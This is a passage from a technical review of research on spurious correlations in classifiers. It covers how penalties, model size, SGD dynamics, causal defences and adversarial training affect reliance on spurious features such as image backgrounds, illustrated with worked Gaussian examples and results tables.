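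When m₂ exceeds the limit of 10.7, the equation can have three solutions for values of ζ close to 1. The middle one is a local minimum of training accuracy, and the other two usually differ slightly in accuracy, so Wang and Wang are wrong to call all three optimal. The difference can be so small that training accuracy gives little basis for choosing between a classifier with a moderate weight on the spurious feature and one with a large weight.

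Wang and Wang also call their linear classifier Bayes-optimal, but a non-linear rule does slightly better. The evidence from z₂ should level off at log-odds of ln(19), or 2.94, because even a perfectly clear background is misleading in 5% of examples. A rule with this limit is 95.1% accurate on the training distribution but only about 36% accurate on conflicting examples, so the restriction to linear classifiers is not the main reason for the reliance on z₂.

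### Tests on images

The separabilities of features in real images are unknown, so Wang and Wang estimated m₁ and m₂ from a model's accuracy on balanced test data after training at ζ = 0.9 and ζ = 0.999, then predicted its accuracy at other values of ζ. They tested linear models on simple images and three kinds of network on Waterbirds and on CIFAR-10 pictures of aeroplanes and cars. In the CIFAR-10 pictures, the spurious feature was a second image or a black square in the corner. The predictions were close in every case except AlexNet, an older network, on Waterbirds. Predicting accuracy between ζ = 0.9 and ζ = 0.999 is an easy test, because the two estimates were fitted to the accuracies at those values. The predictions down to ζ = 0.5 are a harder test because they are further from the fitted points.

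They also changed the separabilities directly, which is stronger evidence that separability matters. They added a term to the training loss that brings the two groups of the spurious attribute closer together in the network's last hidden layer, relative to the distance between the two classes. This raised average accuracy on balanced data for all 12 combinations of dataset and network, without changing the share of conflicting training examples. For AlexNet on the CIFAR-10 images with black squares, average accuracy rose from 80.7% to 89.0%. The method requires knowing the spurious attribute of every training image.

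### A change of population instead of an attack

In the shifted-Gaussian model, an adversary with a budget of 2η shifts a weak feature's distribution from N(ηy, 1) to N(-ηy, 1). In the mixture, the spurious feature of a conflicting example follows N(-yμ₂, Σ₂) instead of N(yμ₂, Σ₂). Both changes put the feature's mean on the side of the wrong class and reduce the accuracy of a classifier that learned the original correlation. But the adversary moves each input, whereas in the mixture the inputs stay the same and conflicting examples become more common.

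Reversing a spurious feature can take a much larger change than reversing a weak one. If the spurious feature is a single number with variance 1 and m₂ is 4, its centres are at +2 and -2, so an adversary would have to move it by 4 to swap them. The budget of 0.06 that reverses every weak feature in the earlier example would hardly affect it.

A change of population may also be less harmful than the worst case. Wang and Wang show that a fixed classifier's accuracy changes linearly with the share of test examples in which the attribute agrees with the label. In the example, accuracy rises from 28.0% when no examples agree to 98.1% when all do. The classifier is more accurate than one that uses only the core feature when the share is above about 80%. Whether using the background is a mistake thus depends on where people will use the classifier, which the developer can't learn from the training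 data.

In the shifted-Gaussian model, the strong feature x₁ is a closer counterpart of the spurious attribute than the weak features are. If x₁'s reliability p were lower in a new population, a classifier that relied on x₁ would lose accuracy even though x₁ is robust.

### Reliance caused by a penalty on large weights

In the mixture, the spurious feature adds information because the core feature is noisy. But a trained model can rely somewhat on a spurious feature even when that feature adds no information. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) studies linear regression on Gaussian data in which the output depends only on core features and random noise. On average, the fitted model relies on the spurious features when training penalizes large weights, but not otherwise.

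For example, suppose a core and a spurious number both have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and the output equals the core number. Ordinary regression on unlimited data gives the core number a weight of 1 and the spurious number a weight of 0. Adding a penalty of 0.1 times the sum of squared weights changes these to about 0.73 and 0.23. Two moderate weights have a smaller sum of squares than one large weight, and because the two numbers are nearly interchangeable, splitting the weight between them reduces accuracy only slightly.

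A developer could avoid this by dropping the penalty, but with limited data a penalty often reduces the error on new examples. Bombari and Mondelli proved that, at the penalty with the lowest test error on the training distribution, the model relies on the spurious features to some degree, and this reliance increases with the penalty. Choosing the penalty by its results on held-out data from the same source therefore tends to produce a model that relies on those features.

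### Large models and rare groups

If developers know which training examples conflict, they can give those examples more weight in the loss, so that every combination of label and spurious attribute counts equally. In the mixture, this has the same effect as setting ζ to 0.5, so the best linear classifier ignores the spurious feature.

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, found that this remedy fails for models large enough to fit every training example. They trained networks of different widths to recognise blond hair in CelebA, where few of the blond people are men. The narrowest network had an error rate of 25.6% on its worst group. Wider networks that made no training errors had worst-group error rates above 60%, although their average error was lower. On Waterbirds, the lowest worst-group error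 was 26.6% for a small model but 42.4% for models that fitted all the training data.

Sagawa and colleagues argue that a large model can memorise individual examples, for instance by using noise unique to each one, and that training favours solutions that memorise as little as possible. With 1,000 training examples from the mixture with ζ = 0.95, m₁ = 1 and m₂ = 4, a model that uses only the core feature misclassifies about 159, which it has to memorise. A model that uses only the spurious feature has to memorise about 70, most of them conflicting examples. On this account, training favours the spurious feature because it requires less memorisation, but memorising the conflicting training examples doesn't help with new ones.

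Extra weight on the rare examples can't prevent this. Once a linear model can fit every example, minimising the logistic loss with a vanishing penalty leads to the classifier with the smallest coefficients that gives every example a margin of at least 1. Changing how much each example counts in the loss doesn't change this classifier. Sagawa and colleagues used this to prove that the error on the worst group is at least two-thirds when there are enough noise features, at least 2,000 agreeing examples for every conflicting one, and a spurious feature much less noisy than the core one. Without noise features, the reweighted classifier's worst-group error is below a quarter.

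Discarding most of the common examples works better, because it reduces how many examples a model must memorise if it relies on the core feature. Sagawa and colleagues kept 3.4% of the CelebA training data, with groups of equal size, and a large network trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1%. Its average error was 11.1%, about the same as the 11.3% of the small network trained on all the reweighted data.

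Larger size is clearly harmful only in combination with reweighting, and these results don't show that larger models rely more on spurious features under ordinary training. Sagawa and colleagues found that without reweighting, the error on the worst group was high at every size. One reason can be seen in the mixture, where even a linear classifier with no capacity to memorise gets 72% of conflicting examples wrong. *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (Maity, Roy and colleagues, 2022) cites more extensive experiments by Pham and colleagues in which larger networks did as well or better on the worst group. It also proves that, in a type of regression with random non-linear features, enlarging a model beyond the point where it fits all its training data improves predictions for the minority. In that setting the two groups differ in how the output depends on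 the input, and there is no separate spurious feature, so the result doesn't directly contradict the memorisation argument.

### The simpler feature comes first

The order in which a network learns features can make it ignore a core feature that would give perfect accuracy. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved this in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* for inputs of d numbers, each +1 or -1. The label is -x₁x₂, which is +1 when x₁ and x₂ differ and -1 when they are equal, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). Neither number predicts the label alone, so a network has to learn how they combine. The spurious feature x₃ equals the label in a fraction ζ of examples, and the other numbers are noise.

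They trained a two-layer ReLU network by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a new random batch of examples at each step. This method can learn XOR when there is no spurious correlation. LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that with a strong enough correlation, roughly the same number of steps produces a network whose accuracy, as d grows, approaches 100% on examples where x₃ agrees with the label and 0% on examples where it conflicts. The correlation is strong enough if the share of conflicting examples, 1 - ζ, shrinks faster than 1/log d.

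At first, the weights for both features grow at a rate proportional to their size. But x₃ correlates with the label directly, which gives its weights an initial push about √d times as strong as the push towards XOR. Once x₃ dominates a neuron, x₃ alone determines whether the neuron is active. A neuron that is active when x₃ is +1 then responds to both (+1, -1) and (-1, +1). These inputs have the same label, +1, but push the neuron's weights on x₁ and x₂ in opposite directions, so their effects cancel. By then the network also classifies most examples confidently, which makes the remaining gradient small, as in Li and Li's networks.

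When the share of conflicting examples stays fixed as d grows, the outcome can differ. The typical margin due to x₃ balances at ln(ζ/(1-ζ)), the log-odds that also appear in the equation for τ. If training overshoots this point, the conflicting examples push the spurious weights back down, which can allow XOR to grow. In simulations with d = 100 and a weaker correlation, the network eventually learned XOR and classified both groups correctly, while retaining x₃ in a separate set of neurons.

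LaBonte and Muthukumar also calculated how fast XOR grows at the balance point in a simplified model with one neuron. The rate is 2ζ(1-ζ) ln(ζ/(1-ζ)), which is 0.28 at ζ = 0.95 but only 0.09 at ζ = 0.99. Longer training may therefore help with a moderate correlation, but the training time needed increases sharply as conflicting examples get rarer. These results agree with experiments in *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024), where easier spurious features delayed the learning of core features and remained in the network afterwards.

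The randomness of the training steps may matter too. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) concludes that gradient descent on the full dataset favours shortcuts in the long run, while SGD on small batches favours core features. The XOR theorem also uses SGD, but for a limited number of steps and with very large batches, which make each step much less random. The two results are therefore compatible, but neither shows which effect is stronger in a large network.

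The order of learning affects how developers can correct a network. Just Train Twice stops a first training run early and gives more weight to the examples the network got wrong, on the assumption that these are mostly the conflicting ones. LaBonte and Muthukumar point out that this fails if the run stops before the network has learned the spurious feature. Deep Feature Reweighting retrains only the last layer, so it needs a network that has already learned the core feature. The separate sets of neurons in the simulations with a weaker correlation suggest that this can work. In the extreme case covered by the theorem, however, the network has hardly learned XOR, so a new last layer would have little to use.

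## Does adversarial training reduce reliance on spurious features?

Experiments on image networks have mostly found that adversarial training increases reliance on backgrounds, and in Gaussian models it can increase or reduce reliance on spurious features. Several papers have nevertheless argued that adversarial attacks work by exploiting spurious correlations. If they did, adversarial training would be a convenient alternative to the simplest remedies, because it doesn't require developers to know which training examples conflict with the correlation.

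### The case for a common cause

*Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) proposed that a classifier should be harder to attack if it approximates the causal mechanism behind the label, because such a mechanism keeps working when other conditions change. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *CausalAdv*, developed the idea with a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects:

content → image ← style

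content → label

Content is whatever determines the label, and style is everything else that affects the image. The two are independent. An attacker perturbs the image in a way that depends on the image, the label and the network's parameters.

Although style and label are independent in this graph, they become correlated once the image is known. If a photograph is bright but the lighting was dim, the object itself must be bright, so the lighting then carries information about the object. Zhang and colleagues call this a spurious correlation and write the probability of a label as a sum over possible styles s:

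P(y | x) = sum over s of P(s | x) · P(y | x, s)

An attack could change either factor. They rule out the first because a large change in style would be visible. They conclude that attacks change the second, the relation between the label and the style in a given image, and that networks are vulnerable because they rely too much on this relation.

The conclusion depends on the earlier assumption that an imperceptible perturbation leaves the content unchanged. But people may not notice a change to a faint core feature, and Springer and colleagues found that some non-robust features come from the object. The graph also treats style and content as independent, which rules out the usual kind of spurious correlation, such as a meadow that appears behind most cows. An argument based on this graph therefore can't show that resisting attacks would make a classifier ignore meadows.

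### What the causal defences achieve

The defence that Zhang and colleagues derived from the graph adds a second classifier, g, that predicts the label from style alone. If h is the main classifier and s(x) the estimated style of an image, training minimises

L(h(x + δ), y) + γ·L(h(x), y) + λ·[ L(g(s(x + δ)), y) + β·L(g(s(x)), y) ]

The constants γ, λ and β set the weight of each term. Nobody can observe style directly, so the method estimates it from the part of the network's internal representation that the main classifier doesn't use. When γ and λ are both zero, the method reduces to ordinary adversarial training. A variant uses the network's own predictions as targets in the first term and reduces to TRADES when λ is zero.

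On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the added term improved robust accuracy for both methods. The AutoAttack results are for a larger network than the other two columns:

| Training method | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, 20-step attack | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 83.6% | 51.9% | 49.6% |
| With the style term | 80.4% | 54.4% | 51.6% |
| TRADES | 81.4% | 53.6% | 52.5% |
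| With the style term | 81.2% | 54.6% | 54.1% |

The style term also reduced robust overfitting. Between the best and last saved versions of the network, robust accuracy fell 5.5 points with ordinary adversarial training and 2.6 points with the style term.

These gains don't show that the network relies less on spurious features. The second classifier learns to predict the label from style, so the extra term rewards the network for keeping style predictive under attack. That term doesn't penalize the network for using style. All the test images also came from the same source as the training images, so relying on backgrounds would not have lowered the network's test scores.

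The evidence for later causal defences has the same gap. Kim, Lee and Ro (2023), in *Demystifying Causal Features on Adversarial Examples and Causal Inoculation for Robust Network*, estimated the causal features of adversarially trained networks using instrumental-variable regression, a statistical method for separating causal effects from the influence of hidden common causes. They then built these features into other defences to make those defences more robust.

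In *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied adversarial training that also uses inverse adversarial examples, which are images perturbed to make the network more confident in the right class. Using attention maps, which estimate which parts of an image most influence a prediction, they found that these perturbations shift a network's attention from the object to the background. A network trained with these examples also attended to the background more than an ordinary adversarially trained one. Yet this training gave a robust accuracy of 40.2% on ImageNet, slightly above the 38.9 to 40.0% of five other defences, so greater robustness can accompany more attention to the background.

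Luo and colleagues also removed the backgrounds from 50 images of each ImageNet class. Accuracy fell sharply for some classes but barely changed or rose for others. They therefore designed a defence that subtracts the background's contribution only where it seems harmful. On ImageNet at 4/255, this defence had a robust accuracy of 42.9% under AutoAttack, compared with 41.7% for their earlier method, which always subtracts the background's contribution. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the figures were 54.6% and 53.1%.

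However, their test for a harmful background is questionable. It counts a background as supportive or neutral if the network is more confident in the true class given the whole image than given the background alone. Land behind a waterbird would count as supportive or neutral, because land alone gives little confidence in "waterbird", even though this kind of background misleads the network. The defence improves robustness, but perhaps not by removing misleading backgrounds. They didn't test the finished method on images that pair objects with unusual backgrounds.

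### A regression model with core and spurious features

Moayeri and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion from *CausalAdv*. They study a linear regression in which the inputs follow N(0, Σ) and the output is a weighted sum of the core features plus Gaussian noise. The spurious features correlate with the core ones but do not affect the output, so standard training with unlimited data gives them zero weight.

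An adversary who knows the weights w can move the prediction by up to ε‖w‖*, where ‖w‖* depends on the norm that limits the perturbation:

- An ℓ1 budget limits the sum of the absolute changes, so the adversary spends everything on the feature with the largest weight, and ‖w‖* is the absolute value of that weight.
- For an ℓ2 budget, ‖w‖* is the length of w.
- For an ℓ∞ budget, ‖w‖* is the sum of the absolute weights, as in the earlier formula for the worst-case margin.

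The adversary always pushes the prediction further from the true output, so an error of size |r| grows to |r| + ε‖w‖*. If R is the standard deviation of the error without an attack, the average of |r| is √(2/π)·R, or about 0.80R. Squaring and averaging gives the adversarial loss:

R² + 2√(2/π)·εR‖w‖* + ε²‖w‖*²

Moayeri and colleagues proved this formula and showed that the loss is convex, so any local minimum is global. The weights with the smallest R no longer minimise the loss, because a smaller ‖w‖* can more than offset a slightly larger error.

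The example from the previous section shows how the three norms differ. A core and a spurious number both have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and the output equals the core number. With a budget of 0.55, the formula gives these weights:

| Adversary | Core weight | Spurious weight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| ℓ1 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| ℓ2 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| ℓ∞ | 1 | 0 |
| ℓ∞, spurious number multiplied by 3 | 0.66 | 0.09 |

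If the model used only the core number, an ℓ1 or ℓ2 adversary could spend the whole budget on it. Spreading the weight over both numbers lowers ‖w‖* at little cost in accuracy, for the same reason as with a penalty on large weights. For an ℓ2 adversary, a budget of 0.55 gives the same weights as the penalty of 0.1 did. (Without noise in the output, an ℓ2 budget below about 0.35 changes nothing, but with noise any budget shifts some weight.)

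An ℓ∞ adversary can change both numbers by the full budget at once, so splitting the weight between them does not reduce its effect on the prediction. Splitting the weight can help if the spurious number has a larger scale. If that number is multiplied by 3, a third of the weight contributes the same amount to the prediction, and the adversary can shift the prediction only a third as much through it. The weight of 0.09 in the last row has the same effect as 0.28 on the original scale. When the output contains noise, the spurious number gets weight if and only if its scale is more than 1/0.9, or about 1.11, times the core number's, unless the budget is so large that both weights are zero.

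The earlier result that an ℓ2 adversary leaves the proportions of the weights unchanged doesn't apply here, because it assumed uncorrelated features with equal variances.

This reliance increases error when the correlation disappears. If the two numbers become independent in a new population, the mean squared error of the ℓ2-trained model rises from 0.015 to 0.13, and that of the ℓ1-trained model rises from 0.05 to 0.50. The model with weights 1 and 0 still makes no errors.

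Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with two core and three spurious features. They measured reliance as the spurious features' share of the sum of squared weights. This share rose with the adversary's budget under ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, but under ℓ∞ attacks it rose only when they enlarged the spurious features. For a large ℓ1 budget, the share levelled off at the proportion of features that were spurious, because the weights had become equal. When they disturbed the correlations, the performance of models trained on all the features always degraded more than that of models trained only on the core ones.

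The theory covers the loss on the whole distribution, so it leaves out the effects of a limited training set. It also assumes that core and spurious features are separate inputs, which fits better when the spurious feature is the background than when it is the object's colour.

### Tests on twenty robust networks

Moayeri and colleagues then tested 20 ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 networks that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet. Each architecture was trained with five ℓ2 budgets from 0.25 to 5 and five ℓ∞ budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255.

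They first compared two kinds of altered test data. ImageNet-C adds noise, blur and similar corruptions, which degrade both object and background but keep them together. ObjectNet contains photos of household objects that people took at home, with unusual backgrounds, angles and object positions. Relative to their accuracy on ordinary ImageNet, all the networks did roughly equally well on ImageNet-C, but the robust ones did worse on ObjectNet. This suggests that robust networks have particular trouble when familiar correlations no longer hold, although ObjectNet's unusual angles and rotations could explain part of the difference. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* likewise cites earlier findings that adversarial robustness does not carry over to natural changes in the data.

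ImageNet-9, which Xiao and colleagues built, isolates the effect of the background with two sets of images. In one set, each object has a background from another image of its own class. In the other, the background comes from a random class. The background gap is the difference in accuracy between the two sets. Nine of the ten ℓ2-trained networks and five of the ten ℓ∞-trained ones had a larger gap than standard networks. Random backgrounds caused a relative drop in accuracy of 18.9% for the ResNet-50 trained with the largest ℓ2 budget, compared with 9.7% for the standard ResNet-50.

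In the Waterbirds experiment, each network's features were kept fixed and only a new last layer was trained. The background matches the type of bird in 95% of the training images. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), which introduced the dataset, lists 4,795 training images, of which only 56 show a waterbird on land. All ten networks adversarially trained with ℓ2 perturbations, and six of the ten trained with ℓ∞ perturbations, had a larger accuracy gap between images with matching and conflicting backgrounds than standard networks did. Because the features were fixed, this shows that robust networks had already learned features that make the background comparatively easy to use.

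Lower standard accuracy could explain some of this. The ResNet-50 with the largest ℓ2 budget classifies 56.1% of ordinary ImageNet images correctly, compared with 75.8% for the standard one, and Xiao and colleagues found that more accurate networks cope better with changed backgrounds. But accuracy can't explain why ℓ2 training had a stronger effect than ℓ∞ training. The ResNet-50 with the largest ℓ∞ budget has almost the same standard accuracy, 54.5%, and the networks with smaller budgets also form ℓ2 and ℓ∞ pairs with similar accuracy. The regression model also predicts the difference between the norms.

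Adding noise to parts of an image gave a similar result. If noise on the object lowers accuracy more than noise on the background, the network depends more on the object. Both kinds of adversarial training reduced this dependence on the object in a task with ten broad classes, but only ℓ2 training did so with all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that backgrounds differ less between the 1,000 fine classes, so a smaller change makes a background fit the wrong class. In their model, this means the spurious features have a smaller scale. They didn't measure the scale, so this is a conjecture.

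### A spurious colour that made networks more robust

If spurious correlations caused adversarial vulnerability, adding one to the training data should make a network easier to attack. Moayeri and colleagues tested this by tinting CIFAR-10 images. They made most images from the first five classes redder and most from the other five greener, and reversed the tints for a minority. They trained networks in the standard way and attacked them on test images with the same tints.

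Robust accuracy rose as the tint became more reliable. Standard accuracy rose too, but the difference in robust accuracy between the strongest and weakest correlations was up to four times the difference in standard accuracy. The tint raises one colour channel by 0.25, and an adversary with the common ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 could undo only an eighth of that. The tint therefore still helps the model narrow the possible classes to five under attack.

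They found the same with brightness instead of colour, and with the backgrounds in ImageNet-9. For the ImageNet-9 test, they fine-tuned networks on images whose backgrounds either matched the class or came from random classes. Matching backgrounds raised accuracy under attack, nearly always by more than they raised standard accuracy.

The tints are artificial, and the test images kept the correlation. If most of the tints had been reversed at test time, the same networks would probably have done badly even without an attack. The experiment still refutes the general claim that spurious correlations make networks vulnerable. It also shows that relying on spurious correlations can raise a network's robust accuracy when the test data come from the training distribution.

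### When robust training reduces the reliance

In a few of the wider networks that Moayeri and colleagues tested, ℓ∞ training seemed to make the network rely less on backgrounds than standard training did. Their regression model can't produce this outcome, because standard training in that model already gives the spurious features zero weight. In the mixture from the previous section, standard training does use the spurious feature, so adversarial training can raise or lower its weight.

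Wang and colleagues analysed this case in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*. Ordinary adversarial training is hard to analyse because the perturbations change whenever the classifier does, so they replaced it with two stages:

1. Fit a linear classifier to unperturbed data, and move every training example by the full budget in the direction that lowers this classifier's margin most.
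2. Fit a second classifier to the moved examples, and test it on an unperturbed population in which the spurious attribute agrees with the label half the time.

For an ℓ∞ budget, the shortcut gives exactly the classifier with the best robust accuracy if no weight changes sign between the stages. Under this budget, the worst perturbation for a linear classifier depends only on the signs of its weights, so it is the same for both classifiers. For an ℓ2 budget, the worst perturbation also depends on the relative sizes of the weights, so the shortcut is an approximation.

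The main finding is that ℓ∞ perturbations can reduce reliance on the spurious feature if its correlation with the label is only moderate. If the correlation is very strong, this still happens when the core feature is easier to separate than the spurious one. When the spurious feature is easier to separate and the correlation is strong, both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations reduce the classifier's accuracy on the balanced population.

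A case with two one-dimensional features of variance 1 shows why. Let the core feature have mean shift μ₁ and the spurious one μ₂. The spurious attribute agrees with the label in a share ζ of the training examples, so the label times the spurious feature averages (2ζ - 1)μ₂. An ℓ∞ attack reduces the two averages to

core feature: μ₁ - ε

spurious feature: (2ζ - 1)μ₂ - ε

The attack subtracts the same amount from the averages of the spurious and core features, so the smaller average shrinks by a larger proportion. The spurious feature loses proportionally more when a moderate correlation makes its average small, or when an easily separable core feature makes the core average large.

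A second effect instead increases reliance on the spurious feature. The attack lowers every margin by the same amount. Examples whose attribute agrees with the label have larger margins, so few of them are close to the decision boundary without the attack, and the attack brings many more near it. Extra weight on the spurious feature keeps these examples on the correct side. With an ℓ2 budget and equal variances, only this second effect remains, because the attack reduces the margin by ε times the length of w, regardless of how the weight is divided among the features. In this setting, ℓ2 adversarial training therefore always increases reliance on a spurious feature that agrees with the label more than half the time.

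The next table gives the accuracy on a balanced population of the linear classifier with the highest robust accuracy on the training distribution:

| μ₁ | μ₂ | ζ | No adversary | ℓ2 budget of 0.5 | ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.95 | 63.0% | 54.5% | 52.3% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.95 | 96.4% | 96.1% | 97.2% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.6 | 83.7% | 83.0% | 84.1% |

The first row is the earlier example with a 95% correlation. Under the ℓ∞ budget, the classifier's accuracy on conflicting examples falls from 28.0% to 5.9%. In the third row, the spurious feature's average is 0.4, which is less than the budget, so the classifier drops the feature and reaches the 84.1% accuracy that the core feature gives alone. The same threshold applies to the weak features in the shifted-Gaussian model.

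The threshold can also remove the core feature and keep the spurious one. In the first row, the spurious feature's average is 1.8 and the core feature's is 1, so any ℓ∞ budget from 1 up to 1.8 would produce a classifier that uses only the spurious feature.

Comparing the two averages gives a rough guide to the direction of the effect. For μ₁ = 1 and μ₂ = 2, the averages are equal at ζ = 0.75, but adversarial training with a small ℓ∞ budget stops reducing reliance on the spurious feature once ζ reaches about 0.71.

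### How far the 2026 results reach

Wang and colleagues used a budget of 0.01 with mean shifts between 0.5 and 3, so the attack moved each feature by at most 2% of its mean shift. With so small a budget, the effects are small. Balanced accuracy falls by about half a percentage point in the first row of the table and rises by about a hundredth of a point in the other two.

They tested the predictions on artificial data with two features, and the results matched. They also ran ordinary adversarial training, with a new perturbation at every step, and saw the same pattern, which supports their use of the shortcut. They found apparent gains from ℓ2 perturbations in a few settings, but attribute them to noise because neighbouring settings didn't show the same gain. The argument above supports this view.

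The analysis includes no tests on images. Researchers can choose how strongly a background correlates with the label in a dataset, but they have no reliable way to measure how separable the core and spurious features of real images are, especially while adversarial training is changing what the network computes. The analysis therefore gives a possible reason why some ℓ∞-trained networks relied less on backgrounds, but can't confirm it.

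### Cost to the adversary is what matters

The theories agree that the adversarial loss depends on how well a feature predicts the output in the training data and how much of the perturbation budget it takes to change the feature. Whether the feature is core or spurious does not matter, because the training data contain no information about which correlations will last. Adversarial training therefore removes features that small perturbations can change and shifts weight to those that require larger ones.

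Zhang and colleagues are right about faint spurious features, because an ℓ∞ adversary with a large enough budget cancels them. But it also cancels faint core features, so the network has to rely more on whatever features remain, including conspicuous backgrounds. This fits the finding that robust networks depend less on the object and more on the background.

Attacks can also exploit a network's response to a background. *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025) trained networks on altered Waterbirds images with new labels, much as Ilyas and colleagues had done with CIFAR-10. Networks trained on adversarial perturbations relied more on the spurious correlation than networks trained on plausible counterfactuals, which are changes that turn an image into a believable example of another class. This is possibly because the perturbations contained the patterns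 that the attacked network used to detect backgrounds. Training on plausible counterfactuals also gave a worst-group accuracy 12% higher than standard training did. A robust network may rely on the background no less than a standard network does, but detect it in a way that is harder to manipulate.

Developers who want a classifier that resists both attacks and changes of population therefore have to deal with the spurious correlation separately. In the mixture, balancing the training data so that ζ = 0.5 makes the product of the label and the spurious feature average to zero. The linear classifier with the best robust accuracy then gives that feature no weight, whether attacks are bounded in the ℓ2 or the ℓ∞ norm. In the regression model, adversarial training likewise leaves the spurious feature unused if it is uncorrelated with the core feature. For large networks, upweighting rare examples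 may not be enough, as Sagawa and colleagues found for standard training. Discarding common examples leaves fewer images for robust training, which already needs more data than standard training.
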